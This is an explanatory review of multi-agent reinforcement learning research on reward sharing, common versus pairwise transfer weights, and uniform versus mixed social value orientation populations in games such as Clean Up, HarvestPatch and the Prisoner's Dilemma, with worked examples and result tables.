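McKee and colleagues found that agents in their own uniform populations specialised in very different behaviour, even though they all had the same weight. When every agent had a target angle of 90°, each preferred the reward to go to others, and they could not all get what they wanted. Most agents did the work that benefited the group, while a few specialised in collecting the reward, against their own preferences. McKee and colleagues describe this as breaking the symmetry of a shared motivation.

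McKee and colleagues' claim is more convincing as a point about how each agent behaves in different groups. They report that the agents doing the group's work kept doing it even when all the other members of their group changed between episodes. A flexible agent would clean when nobody else was cleaning and pick apples when others were keeping the river clean. They regard the fixed roles as a failure to learn policies that work in general. So the weakness they identified is that individual agents were inflexible, which is compatible with large differences between agents.

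### What carries over to a designer

Agents with a common weight resemble the economy that Kirman and Koch studied, where everyone has the same preferences but the group's behaviour is still hard to predict. The closest equivalent of a representative agent is a single central learner that controls every agent and maximises the team reward. Independent agents with the team reward are an intermediate case. They share one objective but make separate decisions, and they can still fail to coordinate, as did the groups of seven in Commons Harvest that collected fewer apples than one agent alone. The comparison by McKee and colleagues is therefore a useful warning about ignoring differences between agents, but it does not describe what a common weight does.

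Much of Kirman's criticism concerns economists' attempts to find one set of preferences that explains the observed behaviour of many people. Gorman's condition and the proofs about total demand show how rarely this is possible. Designers do not have this problem because they choose the agents' preferences. They therefore know whether the agents have the same ones, though they are still uncertain how the agents will behave.

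The distinction disappears when researchers use agents to model people, as McKee and colleagues suggest doing in social psychology. People's concern for others varies, and an average can mislead even in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma. There, a player with a built-in reward mixture cooperates if its retained share is below 0.75. Suppose two people have shares of 0.6 and 0.8. Two players with the average share of 0.7 would both cooperate and earn 6 points between them, but the real pair would earn 4 because the second person would defect.

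The welfare objection applies to designers only under some reward-sharing formulas. Reward exchange only moves points between agents, so their shared rewards always add up to the collective return. If a change lowered every agent's shared reward, it would also lower the collective return, so the situation of Ann and Ben cannot arise. The collective return can still rise while most agents lose, if one agent gains enough.

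Formulas that subtract penalties give no such guarantee. For example, two agents might have the SVO penalty with a target of 45° and a weight of 2. If each has 1 point, neither incurs a penalty. If one has 2.5 points and the other has none, the collective return rises from 2 to 2.5, but both are 45° from their target and lose 1.57. Their utilities are then 0.93 and −1.57, so both prefer the equal split, while a researcher who ranks groups by collective return would choose the unequal one. This matters if the penalty represents how people feel about inequality, because the collective return then leaves out something they care about. If the penalty is only a training device, nobody is harmed when an agent misses its target.

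Kirman's point about testing applies to designers. An experiment with a common weight jointly tests whether sharing a certain amount of reward helps and whether every agent should share the same amount. If a group performs badly at every common weight, the results do not show whether sharing is the wrong remedy for that game or the agents need different weights.

His warning about policy changes also applies when a change affects some agents more than others. In the games that Willis and colleagues used, all agents have the same abilities, so estimating one threshold for the whole group is reasonable. If a designer gave two of the seven agents in Clean Up a weaker cleaning tool, the agents would no longer be equally tempted to leave the river, and the old estimate might not suit either kind of agent. Willis and colleagues suggest that a group with several types of agent could use a separate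 sharing parameter for each pair of types.

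## What one common weight costs when agents differ

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, play a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that cooperates gives 1.5 points to each of the other two. An agent that defects gives nothing and takes points for itself. A and B can each take 0.5 points, while C can take 2. If all three cooperate, each gets 3 points. If all three defect, A and B get 0.5 each and C gets 2.

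When all agents keep the same share of their own reward, the threshold formula implies that A and B cooperate if that share is below 3/4, and C if it is below 3/7 (about 0.43). A designer who overlooked this difference might use the average temptation of 1 point and calculate a threshold of 0.6. At that share C still defects, because it gains 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points from defecting and loses only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 through the others' losses. The group then earns 8 points instead of 9. A representative agent with the average temptation would cooperate at any share below 0.6, so a model based on that agent would not show C's defection.

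The designer can get C to cooperate too by lowering the common weight below 3/7. Perfectly rational agents lose nothing, since the group earns the full 9 points. For learning agents, however, A's and B's rewards now depend more on the others than they need to. By the earlier noise formula, A needs about 6 per cent more samples to learn an individual skill at a share of 3/4 than it would from its own reward alone, but 89 per cent more at 3/7. A common weight has to be low enough for the most tempted agent, so every other agent learns from a noisier reward than necessary.

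If the designer is only changing a training signal, they can fix this simply by letting A and B keep just under 3/4 and C just under 3/7. No points change hands, so all three agents still collect 3 points each. A contract is harder to adjust because the transfers have to balance.

### Directing transfers to particular agents

Under reward exchange, each agent splits what it gives up equally among the others. Willis and colleagues also studied contracts in which an agent can give different amounts to different agents. They write such a contract as a transfer matrix, in which row *i* lists where agent *i*'s reward goes and column *i* lists what agent *i* receives. For A, B and C, one such matrix is:

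| | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From A** | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **From B** | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **From C** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each row adds up to 1 because the agents cannot create or destroy points, but the columns don't have to. C's column adds up to 1.4 because C keeps 0.6 of its own reward and gets 0.4 of each of the other agents' rewards.

If C defects, it keeps 0.6 of the 2 points it takes, which is 1.2. A and B each lose 1.5 points, and C bears 0.4 of each loss, which also totals 1.2. If A defects, it keeps 0.3 points and bears 0.2 of C's loss of 1.5, which is also 0.3. The same holds for B, so all three agents are indifferent between cooperating and defecting. These are limiting values, like the other thresholds below, and the agents would have to keep slightly less than 0.6 to prefer cooperation.

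The general self-interest level, g*, is the largest share that every agent can keep when transfers may differ between pairs. For these agents, g* is 0.6, compared with an s* of 3/7. They cannot keep more than 0.6 because at that share they give up 0.4 each, or 1.2 in total, and C needs 0.8 while A and B need 0.2 each, which uses the full 1.2.

The designer who used the average temptation therefore chose the right amount of sharing but directed it to the wrong agents. The average gives the right amount only if the temptations are not too unequal. If A and B could take 0.25 points each and C could take 2.5, the average would still be 1. But C would need more than A and B give up at a share of 0.6, so g* would fall to 6/11, or about 0.55.

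The agents do not benefit equally from the contract:

| Arrangement | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing, all defect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Common weight of 0.6, C defects | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8 |
| Common weight just below 3/7, all cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Pairwise transfers at 0.6, all cooperate | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 9 |

The most tempted agent earns the most, because the others have to give it more of their rewards to get it to cooperate. A and B would prefer the common weight just below 3/7. They would keep a smaller fraction of their own rewards but get back as much as they gave up. A higher g* therefore doesn't mean each agent ends up with more.

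The contract also gives C a reason to exaggerate how much it could take. If C could really take only 0.5 points, like the others, but convinced them that it could take 2, it would earn 4.2 points instead of 3. Agents with separate interests would need some way to verify how much each could take before they agreed to such a contract.

### Calculating the best transfers

Willis and colleagues calculate g* with a linear program, a standard method for finding the largest value of a quantity when every constraint is a weighted sum. Here the quantity is *z*, the smallest share that any agent keeps. The program looks for the matrix that makes *z* as large as possible under three conditions:

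1. Every agent keeps at least *z* of its own reward.
2. Every entry lies between 0 and 1, and each row adds up to 1.
3. Whatever the others do, no agent receives more after transfers by defecting than by cooperating.

The third condition takes the most computation. Each of the *n* agents faces 2^(*n* − 1) combinations of the others' choices, so the program has *n* × 2^(*n* − 1) constraints. That is 12 for three agents and more than a million for 17. On an ordinary laptop, the researchers' program took 0.02 seconds for 8 agents and 86 seconds for 17, and the time roughly tripled with each extra agent. At that rate, 25 agents would take about six and a half days. The payoff table also becomes unmanageable, since a game with 30 agents requires about 30 billion numbers.

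The program also needs a payoff table as input, so it cannot find the best transfers for Commons Harvest or Clean Up. The training procedure that Willis and colleagues used for those games varies only the common share. A transfer matrix for seven agents has 42 numbers to choose, and there are too many combinations to train a new group for each. Some researchers instead use algorithms that learn the matrix during training.

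Willis and colleagues tried their program on a three-player game whose payoffs follow no pattern. The common threshold was 0.364, and pairwise transfers raised it to 0.487. One player was more tempted to defect than the others and could gain up to 7 points by doing so. In the contract they report, that player's reward for mutual cooperation rose from 9 to 9.92, while the other players' fell from 6 to 5.41 and from 7 to 6.67. As with C, the player who was hardest to persuade did best. The exact split is partly a choice, because other matrices reach the same g* in this game.

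### Who affects whom

Agents with equal temptations can still differ in whom they affect. Suppose *n* agents stand in a circle. An agent that cooperates gives *c* points to the neighbour on its left and nothing to anyone else, and an agent that defects takes *d* points for itself. The two levels are then:

- s* = c / (c + d(n − 1))
- g* = c / (c + d)

With ten agents, *c* = 3 and *d* = 1, the common threshold is 0.25, but with pairwise transfers each agent can keep 0.75.

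The difference comes from where the reward goes. Under the common weight, an agent gives away 75 per cent of its reward in nine equal parts, so only about 8 per cent reaches the one neighbour whose help it depends on. With pairwise transfers, it gives 25 per cent to that neighbour and nothing to anyone else. In both cases the neighbour values the agent's reward a third as much as its own, which is just enough to make it indifferent between helping and not helping. The common weight also makes each agent care about eight others whose rewards its choice does not affect.

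Pairwise transfers have no such advantage, and g* equals s*, if each cooperator divides its *c* points equally among all the others and everyone has the same temptation. If every agent keeps a share *z*, agents receive an average of 1 − *z* from the others. Giving one agent more than this leaves another with less, and the agent with less will be the first to defect. Pairwise transfers can then only reduce the number of transfers. Ten agents could make 10 transfers instead of 90 if each gave its whole 75 per cent to one neighbour and everyone received the same amount.

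Equal influence alone does not guarantee that the two levels match. A, B and C affect each other equally, but pairwise transfers still help them because their temptations differ.

Willis and colleagues also worked out two less regular cases. The table gives the results for *c* = 3 and *d* = 1.

| Who is affected by an agent's choice | s* with 10 agents | g* |
|---|---|---|
| One neighbour | 0.25 | 0.75 |
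| Everyone, but nearer agents more strongly | 0.25 | falls towards 0.43 as the group grows |
| Everyone equally | 0.25 | 0.25 with 10 agents |
| One central agent affects everyone, and the others affect only it | 0.25 | 0.25 with 10 agents |

When influence halves with each step around the circle, agents in a large group need to share rewards only with their two immediate neighbours. Agents further away cooperate because their own neighbours share rewards with them. The general self-interest level therefore never drops below 3/7, however large the group becomes, while the common threshold approaches zero.

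The group with a central agent is the least equal of the four, yet pairwise transfers do not raise the minimum share. The central agent has to share its one reward with nine others, so each gets only a twelfth of it. This is enough to make an outer agent cooperate only if that agent keeps at most a quarter of its own reward.

Each outer agent has to give the central agent only a twelfth of its reward. Another two-thirds is not needed as an incentive, but the outer agent cannot keep it without wanting to defect. Willis and colleagues call this share "excess reward". The outer agents can send it all to the central agent or spread it among the other outer agents. Both contracts have the same g*, but they divide the total reward very differently.

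### When the best outcome needs different roles

*Too Many Cooks in Prison*, the three-player game in which the group does best if exactly one player defects, shows a limitation of common sharing that changing the amount shared cannot remove. Willis and colleagues suggest interpreting the game as a choice about whether to pay tax. Taxes fund valuable public projects, but if everyone pays, the government has more money than good projects need and wastes some of it.

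| Number who defect | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | – | 6 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | – | 0 | 0 |

The three players have identical positions, and a common weight keeps them identical. If sharing makes either defecting or cooperating dominant for one player, it makes that choice dominant for all three. A common weight can therefore make the outcome with a group total of 6 or the outcome with a total of 0 dominant, but never the outcome with a total of 7.

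A common share of 3/5 makes the best outcomes equilibria. But if the players cannot communicate and all follow the same rule, the only rule that no player gains by abandoning is to defect at random half the time. Exactly one player then defects in three cases out of eight, and the total averages 5.25. Under the team reward, players who follow the same rule would defect one time in six and average a total of 6.25, still below the best possible total of 7.

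Separate weights can assign the roles. If the players agree beforehand that player 1 will defect, a matrix of weights found by Willis and colleagues makes this the dominant outcome. Every player keeps 3/11 of its own reward. Player 1 splits the rest equally between the other two, and players 2 and 3 give the rest of theirs to each other. Player 1 receives nothing from the others, so it has no reason to cooperate. It ends up with about 1.1 points, while players 2 and 3 get almost 3 each.

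The retained share of 3/11 (about 0.27) is much lower than 3/5 because a dominant choice has to be best even if player 1 unexpectedly cooperates. If players 2 and 3 can rely on player 1 to follow its own interest and defect, a similar matrix lets everyone keep up to 9/13 (about 0.69). Much of the drop in retained share that seems to come from assigning roles therefore comes from protecting the players against one another's mistakes.

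The players also don't need separate weights if they have a shared signal, such as a public lottery that picks the defector. Willis and colleagues accept a common share of 3/5 as a solution in that case. Learning can sometimes replace the signal, as it did when the full-time cleaner emerged in Clean Up.

### A fair division

The linear program maximises the share that every agent can keep and ignores how the contract divides the total. Willis and colleagues illustrate the problem by tripling the row player's points in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma:

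| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 9, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 12, 0 | 3, 1 |

They also subtract a tiny amount from the 12, so that mutual cooperation has the highest total.

Both levels of self-interest are 1/2 in this game. With only two players, s* and g* always match, because each player can share reward only with the other. Letting one player keep more of its own reward would increase its temptation to defect and reduce the other's reason to cooperate.

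If both players keep half of their reward and give away half, each gets 6 points from mutual cooperation. That is 3 points more than the row player gets from mutual defection, and 5 more than the column player gets. The row player could argue that it should receive more than half of the total because it produced three-quarters of it. It needs to give the column player only 1/18 of its reward to secure that player's cooperation. The other 4/9 it gives away is excess, but if it kept this excess, it would prefer to defect.

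Willis and colleagues suggest that the row player might reasonably propose a different contract, in which it defects, the column player cooperates, and they split the total in the original ratio of three to one. If the row player gives the column player a quarter of its reward and the column player gives nothing in return, they get about 9 and 3 points. The column player still prefers to cooperate, and the total is lower only by the tiny amount the researchers subtracted.

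Willis and colleagues also suggest adding an imaginary player called the lawyer, who collects the excess reward and gives it only to players who cooperated. The row player can then recover some of its own points without gaining a reason to defect. In this game, mutual cooperation would first give the players 6 and 2 points and the lawyer 4. If the players had agreed on a two-to-one ratio, the lawyer would then give each of them 2 points, leaving them with 8 and 4. The players still have to agree on what is fair. Willis and colleagues mention the Shapley value, based on how much each player adds to the groups it could join, but they leave the question to later work.

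Tripling one player's points also lowers the common threshold from 3/4 to 1/2, because it triples the row player's temptation without changing the harm to the column player. The scale of a trained agent's reward is often arbitrary. If one designer gives a robot 1 point per task and another gives a similar robot 3, a common weight will treat the second robot's tasks as three times as important. The designers need to put the rewards on a common scale before they can tell whether the agents really differ.

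### Unequal concern for others in traffic

Separate weights helped A, B and C because they fitted the agents' different temptations. Traffic research instead considers agents in similar situations who differ in how much they care about others. Chen and Kempe (2008), in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, modelled drivers who each make up a negligible part of the traffic. Each driver chooses the route that minimises their own travel time plus β times the delay they cause everyone else. β corresponds to the ratio *k*.

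Chen and Kempe proved that if every driver's β is at least some positive value b, the total travel time is at most 1/b times the lowest possible total. The bound holds on any road network if delays rise with traffic in a fairly regular way. When b is 1/2, for example, the total is at most twice the lowest possible. The guarantee depends on the least altruistic driver, much as a common weight has to suit the most tempted agent.

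They then allowed β to vary between drivers. An equilibrium always exists, even with infinitely many types of driver. They could replace the minimum β in the guarantee with the average only for parallel roads that join one starting point to one destination. Suppose half the drivers have β = 1 and the other half are selfish. The average is 1/2, so on parallel roads the total is at most twice the lowest possible. Chen and colleagues use an earlier result to explain that on a general network the total can be any number of times the lowest possible, even when almost all drivers are fully altruistic and the rest are selfish.

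Chen and colleagues also found that, on parallel roads with a fixed average β, the guarantee on total delay is best when every driver has the same β and worst when some are fully altruistic and the rest completely selfish. When delays rise linearly with traffic and the average is 1/2, total delay is at most 1.07 times the lowest possible if all drivers are alike and 1.14 times if half are altruistic and half selfish, compared with 1.33 times if all are selfish. These are upper limits, so a mixed population may do as well as a uniform one in a particular case.

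This result is consistent with the three-agent example, even though it may seem to favour a common weight. The drivers all choose from the same roads and make the same trip, so there are no differences between them for separate weights to reflect. Varying the weights does not help by itself, and a designer who assigns different weights without considering the agents' situations may weaken the guarantee.

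On more complicated networks, partly altruistic traffic can even be slower than selfish traffic. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studied mixtures of selfish drivers and fully altruistic ones, such as benevolent self-driving cars, on networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side. He compared the worst equilibrium for a mixture with the all-selfish equilibrium. The possible harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic, and it falls to zero as the altruistic fraction approaches zero or one. It is also greater when delays rise more steeply as roads fill up.

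Whether altruism can worsen congestion depends on the shape of the road network. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) shows that altruism is guaranteed to reduce total congestion if no part of the network reproduces Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes everyone's trip longer. A city would therefore need to examine its road map before deciding how many cars should drive altruistically.

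## Comparing uniform and mixed populations

In a simple traffic model, researchers can prove how a mixture of altruistic and selfish drivers will perform. For games such as HarvestPatch and Cleanup, they have to train uniform and mixed populations and compare the results. The comparison depends partly on whether they measure the total reward or how the agents divide it.

### Total, equality and median

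*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* points out that a high collective return does not mean that every agent is well off, so McKee and colleagues also used two other measures.

Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. The coefficient compares every agent's reward with every other agent's:

Gini = (sum of |rᵢ − rⱼ| over all *i* and *j*) / (2*n* × total reward)

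Median return is the reward of the middle agent when the agents are ranked by reward. The table applies all three measures to invented groups of five agents.

| Rewards of the five agents | Collective return | Equality | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 16, 16, 16, 16, 16 | 80 | 1 | 16 |
| 0, 0, 20, 20, 20 | 60 | 0.6 | 20 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The group in which one agent takes everything has the highest collective return, but its low equality and low median return reveal the problem. Equality does not depend on how much there is to share, so five agents with 1 point each score as well as five with 16. The median does not measure how badly off the agents below the middle are, and it is highest in the group where two agents get nothing.

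If *k* out of *n* agents split the total reward equally and the rest get nothing, this formula gives an equality of *k*/*n*, so equality is 0.2 when one agent out of five gets everything. McKee and colleagues describe a scale on which one agent getting everything scores 0, but with 30 agents the difference is small. Equality is also hard to interpret when some rewards are negative or the total is close to zero, as happens in Cleanup when nobody cooperates.

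### The 2020 experiment

McKee and colleagues trained 92 populations of 30 agents in each of the two games, drawing a new random group of five for each episode. Twelve populations were uniform, four each with SVO targets of 0° (selfish agents), 45° and 90° (altruists). For the other 80, which were mixed, the researchers drew each agent's target from a normal distribution. They trained four populations for each of the 20 combinations of five means, from 15° to 75°, and four standard deviations, from 5.6° to 11.3°.

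The agents in a mixed population had fairly similar targets. When the mean was 75° and the standard deviation was 7.5°, about two-thirds of the agents had targets between 67.5° and 82.5°. None of the mixed populations was designed to combine committed altruists with fully selfish agents.

The table gives the average results at the end of training.

| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
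|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

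In Cleanup, the mixed populations with a mean of 75° had the highest return and equality. Their return was more than three times that of the uniform altruists. In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists had the highest return, a third more than the mixed 75° populations, but their equality was only 0.29, compared with 0.76 for the mixed populations. A population of 30 would score 0.29 if about nine agents shared everything equally and the other 21 got nothing.

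Mixed populations had higher median returns than uniform ones in both games. In HarvestPatch, the median return averaged 27.8 across all mixed populations and 15.8 across all uniform ones (p < 0.001). In Cleanup, the averages were 14.4 and 4.2 (p = 0.020).

The size of these figures suggests that the collective return covers all 30 agents. In HarvestPatch, the uniform 45° populations shared 665.9 points almost equally. Divided among 30 agents, that would be about 22 points each, in line with the published medians. On the same assumption, the uniform altruists averaged about 52 points each, but their median was probably only about 6, which is roughly what is needed to bring the average median of the three uniform types down to 15.8.

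### How altruists became unequal

McKee and colleagues had not expected the altruists to share so unequally, with most working for the group and a few collecting the reward. They compare this with an observation from interdependence theory that when one person acts for the other's benefit, the other often does better by following their own interests than by being equally selfless. For example, if two people each insist that the other have the last slice of cake, neither eats it.

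Guo and colleagues describe a similar problem in SocialJax. In the Harvest games, the SVO penalty can lead agents to leave apples for others, which lowers the total harvest. In extreme cases, the agents may pick none.

Fixed roles avoid this standoff but work poorly when the members of a group keep changing. Suppose 24 of the 30 agents only clean and the other six only pick apples. A random group of five then has no picker in about 30 per cent of episodes, and nobody in it earns anything. McKee and colleagues call such fixed roles a variant of the lazy agent problem, because an agent that only cleans ignores the task of collecting apples.

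To see how mixed populations behaved, the researchers chose one successful population for each game and recorded 100 episodes. Both populations had a mean target of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°. Agents with higher targets tended to be in episodes where the others received a larger share of the reward. A target 10° higher was associated with an observed angle about 15° higher in HarvestPatch and 21° higher in Cleanup.

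The agents with higher targets also did more for the group. In HarvestPatch they more often spared the last apple in a patch, and they stayed further away from other agents, so fewer agents ate from the same patch. In Cleanup they removed more pollution and tended to leave for the river while there were still apples to pick. Agents in the mixed populations still differed in how much group work they did, but the differences followed their preferences. Because the researchers recorded only one successful population per game, these results do not show why other mixed populations did badly.

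### Was it the diversity?

McKee and colleagues conclude that agents in mixed populations learn more general and more successful policies. But the best mixed populations had both varied targets and a lower average target than the uniform altruists (75° instead of 90°). The researchers trained no uniform 75° population, so they could not separate the effect of variety from the effect of the lower average.

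Uniform and mixed populations can be compared directly only at 45°, where the difference is small. In HarvestPatch, the mixed populations had a return of 764.1 and the uniform ones 665.9. This gap could easily have arisen by chance, since there were 16 mixed populations and only four uniform ones, and the mixed ones varied widely. Equality was almost the same (0.95 and 0.97). In Cleanup, both types failed, with returns of 6.3 and 1.1.

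The tests of median return pool all the angles, so they do not solve this problem. In Cleanup, every type of population with an average target of 45° or less earned almost nothing, whether uniform or mixed. Above that point, the mixed populations had averages of 60° and 75°, while the uniform ones had only 90°. The tests therefore compare populations that differ in average angle as well as in diversity.

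A better way to isolate the effect of diversity is to compare mixed populations that have the same mean but different standard deviations. McKee and colleagues did this with a statistical model of median return. In HarvestPatch, a larger standard deviation was associated with a slightly higher median return when the mean was also high (interaction p = 0.030). In Cleanup, where mixed populations had their largest advantage, the same interaction was not significant (p = 0.30). A small amount of diversity might still be much better than none, because the comparison included no population with a standard deviation below 5.6°.

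The lower average target could have helped by itself. When only the others have any reward, an agent with a 90° target is at its target, but an agent with a 75° target is 15° off. The 75° agent reaches its target when the others average about 3.7 times its own reward, so it has an extra reason to collect some apples, whatever the other agents prefer. A uniform population at 75° might therefore be more equal than one at 90°.

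Guo and colleagues provide the closest substitute for the missing experiment. They tested uniform groups with the SVO penalty at five angles. In their version of Clean Up, the groups' returns were 51 at 45°, 1,060 at 67.5° and 1,411 at 90°. A uniform group can thus do well at an angle below 75°. The sharp rise between 45° and 67.5° also fits the 2020 results, in which mixed populations began to succeed at a mean of 60°. These returns do not measure how equally the agents shared the apples, and without mixed groups, the experiment cannot show whether diversity would have helped further.

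McKee and colleagues tuned the strength of the SVO penalty on uniform altruists, so the mixed populations' advantage in Cleanup is unlikely to come from settings chosen in their favour.

Besides mixing angles, another alternative to a population of pure altruists is to combine an altruistic preference with a preference for fairness. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* takes this approach and reports high performance in public goods dilemmas.

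### A common weight that worked

Five years after this experiment, Willis and colleagues trained groups that cooperated in Clean Up when every agent kept the same share of its reward, about a quarter. Agents with the same preference can therefore succeed in this game, although the two experiments differed in many ways.

| | McKee and colleagues | Willis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Own reward minus the SVO penalty | Weighted sum of everyone's rewards |
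| Learning algorithm | Advantage actor-critic | Proximal policy optimisation |
| Group | Five agents drawn at random from 30 | The same seven agents throughout |
| Episode length | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
| Earlier training | None reported | Agents first learned to clean and pick alone |

Any of these differences could explain why the later groups succeeded, but the reward formula seems especially important. Under a weighted sum, an agent that picks an apple nobody else would have eaten always gains, and so do the agents it shares with. No agent has a reason to refuse the apple, so the standoff among the 90° altruists does not occur.

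The stable group also matters because an agent that always plays with the same six others can safely specialise. The agents that do the other job will be there in the next episode. Willis and colleagues did not test whether their agents could still cooperate with new partners, so the agents' success does not answer the complaint that agents with a common preference learn inflexible roles.

They also did not report equality or median return. In one of their recordings, one agent cleaned full time and earned nothing directly. If the other six agents in that group picked the same number of apples, equality before sharing would be 6/7, or about 0.86, almost the same as the 0.87 of the mixed 75° populations. The median would be the reward of a typical picker. A population can therefore score high on both measures even if one agent does much of the cleaning and earns nothing from the game.

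### Unfamiliar partners

McKee and colleagues treated a high median return as a sign that agents had learned general policies, meaning ones that work in many different groups. But they measured this return among agents that had trained together. Pairing an agent with partners it hasn't trained with is a more direct test of generality.

Udari Madhushani and her colleagues compared uniform and mixed populations in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They used four games. Three were two-player versions of Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents walk around a map and collect green "cooperate" and red "defect" items. When two agents meet, the proportions of items they carry determine their payoffs. The fourth game, Externality Mushrooms, had five players.

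They first trained a varied set of agents, using the weighted-sum version of SVO. In the two-player games, the targets were −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. An agent at −15° is slightly competitive, because it gives the other's reward a negative weight. For the mushroom game, they added an agent at 90°. The agents learned clearly different behaviour in all four games. Those with higher targets collected a larger proportion of green items, or ate more of the mushrooms that benefit others. The selfish agents in a comparison set all behaved much alike.

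Next, the researchers froze these agents and trained a new, selfish learner with either the varied set or the selfish set. They then tested each learner with Melting Pot partners it had not trained with. In the two-player games, these included partners that always cooperated, always defected, or played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's previous choice.

In two of the games, the learner trained with varied partners learned to adapt to its partner. In this version of Stag Hunt, two cooperators get 4 points each, a defector always gets 2, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. The selfish partners had all learned to defect, so a learner trained with them always defected. A learner trained with varied partners usually cooperated with cooperators and defected against defectors. In Chicken, it tended to cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators, which is the right rule for that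 game.

The method failed in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The varied partners included cooperators and defectors, but none changed their behaviour in response to the learner. Defecting earns more against either kind, so the learner always defected. That strategy does poorly against a tit-for-tat partner. In this version of the game, always defecting earns 5 points once and then 1 point per meeting, while always cooperating earns 3 points every time. Training partners therefore need to differ in how they respond to others as well as in how generous they are.

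The overall scores show little advantage for varied partners. The researchers rescaled each test's results so that the best of the compared agents scored 1 and the worst scored 0, then averaged across tests. In a second version of the training, the learner also played with early and half-trained copies of its partners.

| Game | Varied partners | Selfish partners | Varied, with earlier copies | Selfish, with earlier copies |
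|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.830 | 0.847 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.668 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.702 | 0.783 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.846 |

Varied partners led to a higher score than selfish partners in only two of the eight comparisons, by 0.020 and 0.007. Selfish partners led to higher scores in the other six, by up to 0.082. Each average comes from three training runs, so the smaller gaps may well be due to chance.

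Madhushani and colleagues attribute the result in Chicken to the choice of test partners, most of which tended to defect. The learner trained with varied partners did better against pure cooperators, but few of the test partners were pure cooperators. A different set of partners might have changed the ranking. The researchers could not explain why selfish partners led to better scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since every learner had come to defect against everyone.

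Earlier copies of the partners made more difference in the mushroom game, where they raised the score by 0.145 for the varied set and 0.234 for the selfish set. The researchers suggest that it helps to train with less competent partners as well as skilled ones. Differences in partners' skill may therefore prepare an agent for strangers better than differences in their social preferences do, at least in that game.

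This experiment tests the 2020 claim by McKee and colleagues only indirectly. It measured what one selfish learner gained from training with varied partners, but the claim is about agents that all have social preferences and learn together. Nobody appears to have taken agents from a uniform and a mixed population with the same average target and tested both groups with partners they had not trained with.

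### When specialists help

Researchers also disagree about whether specialisation is a problem. *From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (Xiang, Cross and colleagues, 2023) compared seven ways of training groups of five agents in Clean Up and Harvest. Two of the methods used the SVO penalty. Agents in the mixed group had targets drawn from a distribution with a mean of 75° and a standard deviation of 11.9°, while those in the uniform group all had a target of 30°.

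In Clean Up, the mixed group had by far the highest return of all seven methods. Three of its agents mainly cleaned and two mainly ate apples. Across all groups, the amount of waste cleaned was closely correlated with the group's reward (r = 0.88). Another group received a bonus for exploring, based on how badly its agents predicted what they would see next. It had the same three-to-two split but earned much less because its agents were less skilled and less specialised. Xiang and colleagues conclude that a group does well when its members take on distinct roles and are good at them.

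The uniform group had the highest equality, the reverse of the 2020 result. The difference is likely due to the choice of angle, because McKee and colleagues found low equality among agents whose targets all favored giving the reward to others, which a 30° target does not.

This comparison has the same flaw as the earlier one, because the two groups differed in their average targets as well as their diversity. Each group used the best average angle that a search had found for it, which would make the comparison fairer if the search was thorough. But some groups with similar settings did very well while others did badly. Training was also short, at no more than a million steps, and the researchers kept the best version of each group and tested it in five episodes. When results vary this much, picking the best version can favour a lucky group.

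In Harvest, the uniform group did slightly better than the mixed group, but the SVO groups did not differ substantially from most of the others. The mixed group did best with an average SVO angle of 15° in Harvest and 75° in Clean Up, so copying the mixture from one game to the other would have been a poor choice.

Specialists suit a group with fixed members, while flexible agents suit one whose members change, which helps reconcile the two views of specialisation. Xiang and colleagues trained and tested the same five agents together, so a cleaner could count on the others to pick the apples. McKee and colleagues drew a new group for every episode, so an agent that could do only one job was a liability whenever the group already had enough agents doing it.

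Whether a game rewards specialists depends on how it combines the agents' efforts. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) works this out for teams with a single common reward. Each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. One rule turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and another turns the task scores into the team's reward. The paper compares the best reward agents can achieve when they all divide their effort the same way with the best they can achieve when they may differ.

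Suppose two agents each divide one unit of effort between cleaning and picking. Each task's score is the largest effort that any agent puts into it, and the team's reward is the lower of the two scores. If the agents must act alike, their best reward is 0.5, which they get by splitting their effort evenly. If one cleans and the other picks, the reward is 1. If each task's score is instead the agents' average effort on it, the reward is at most 0.5 however they divide the work, so they gain nothing by specialising.

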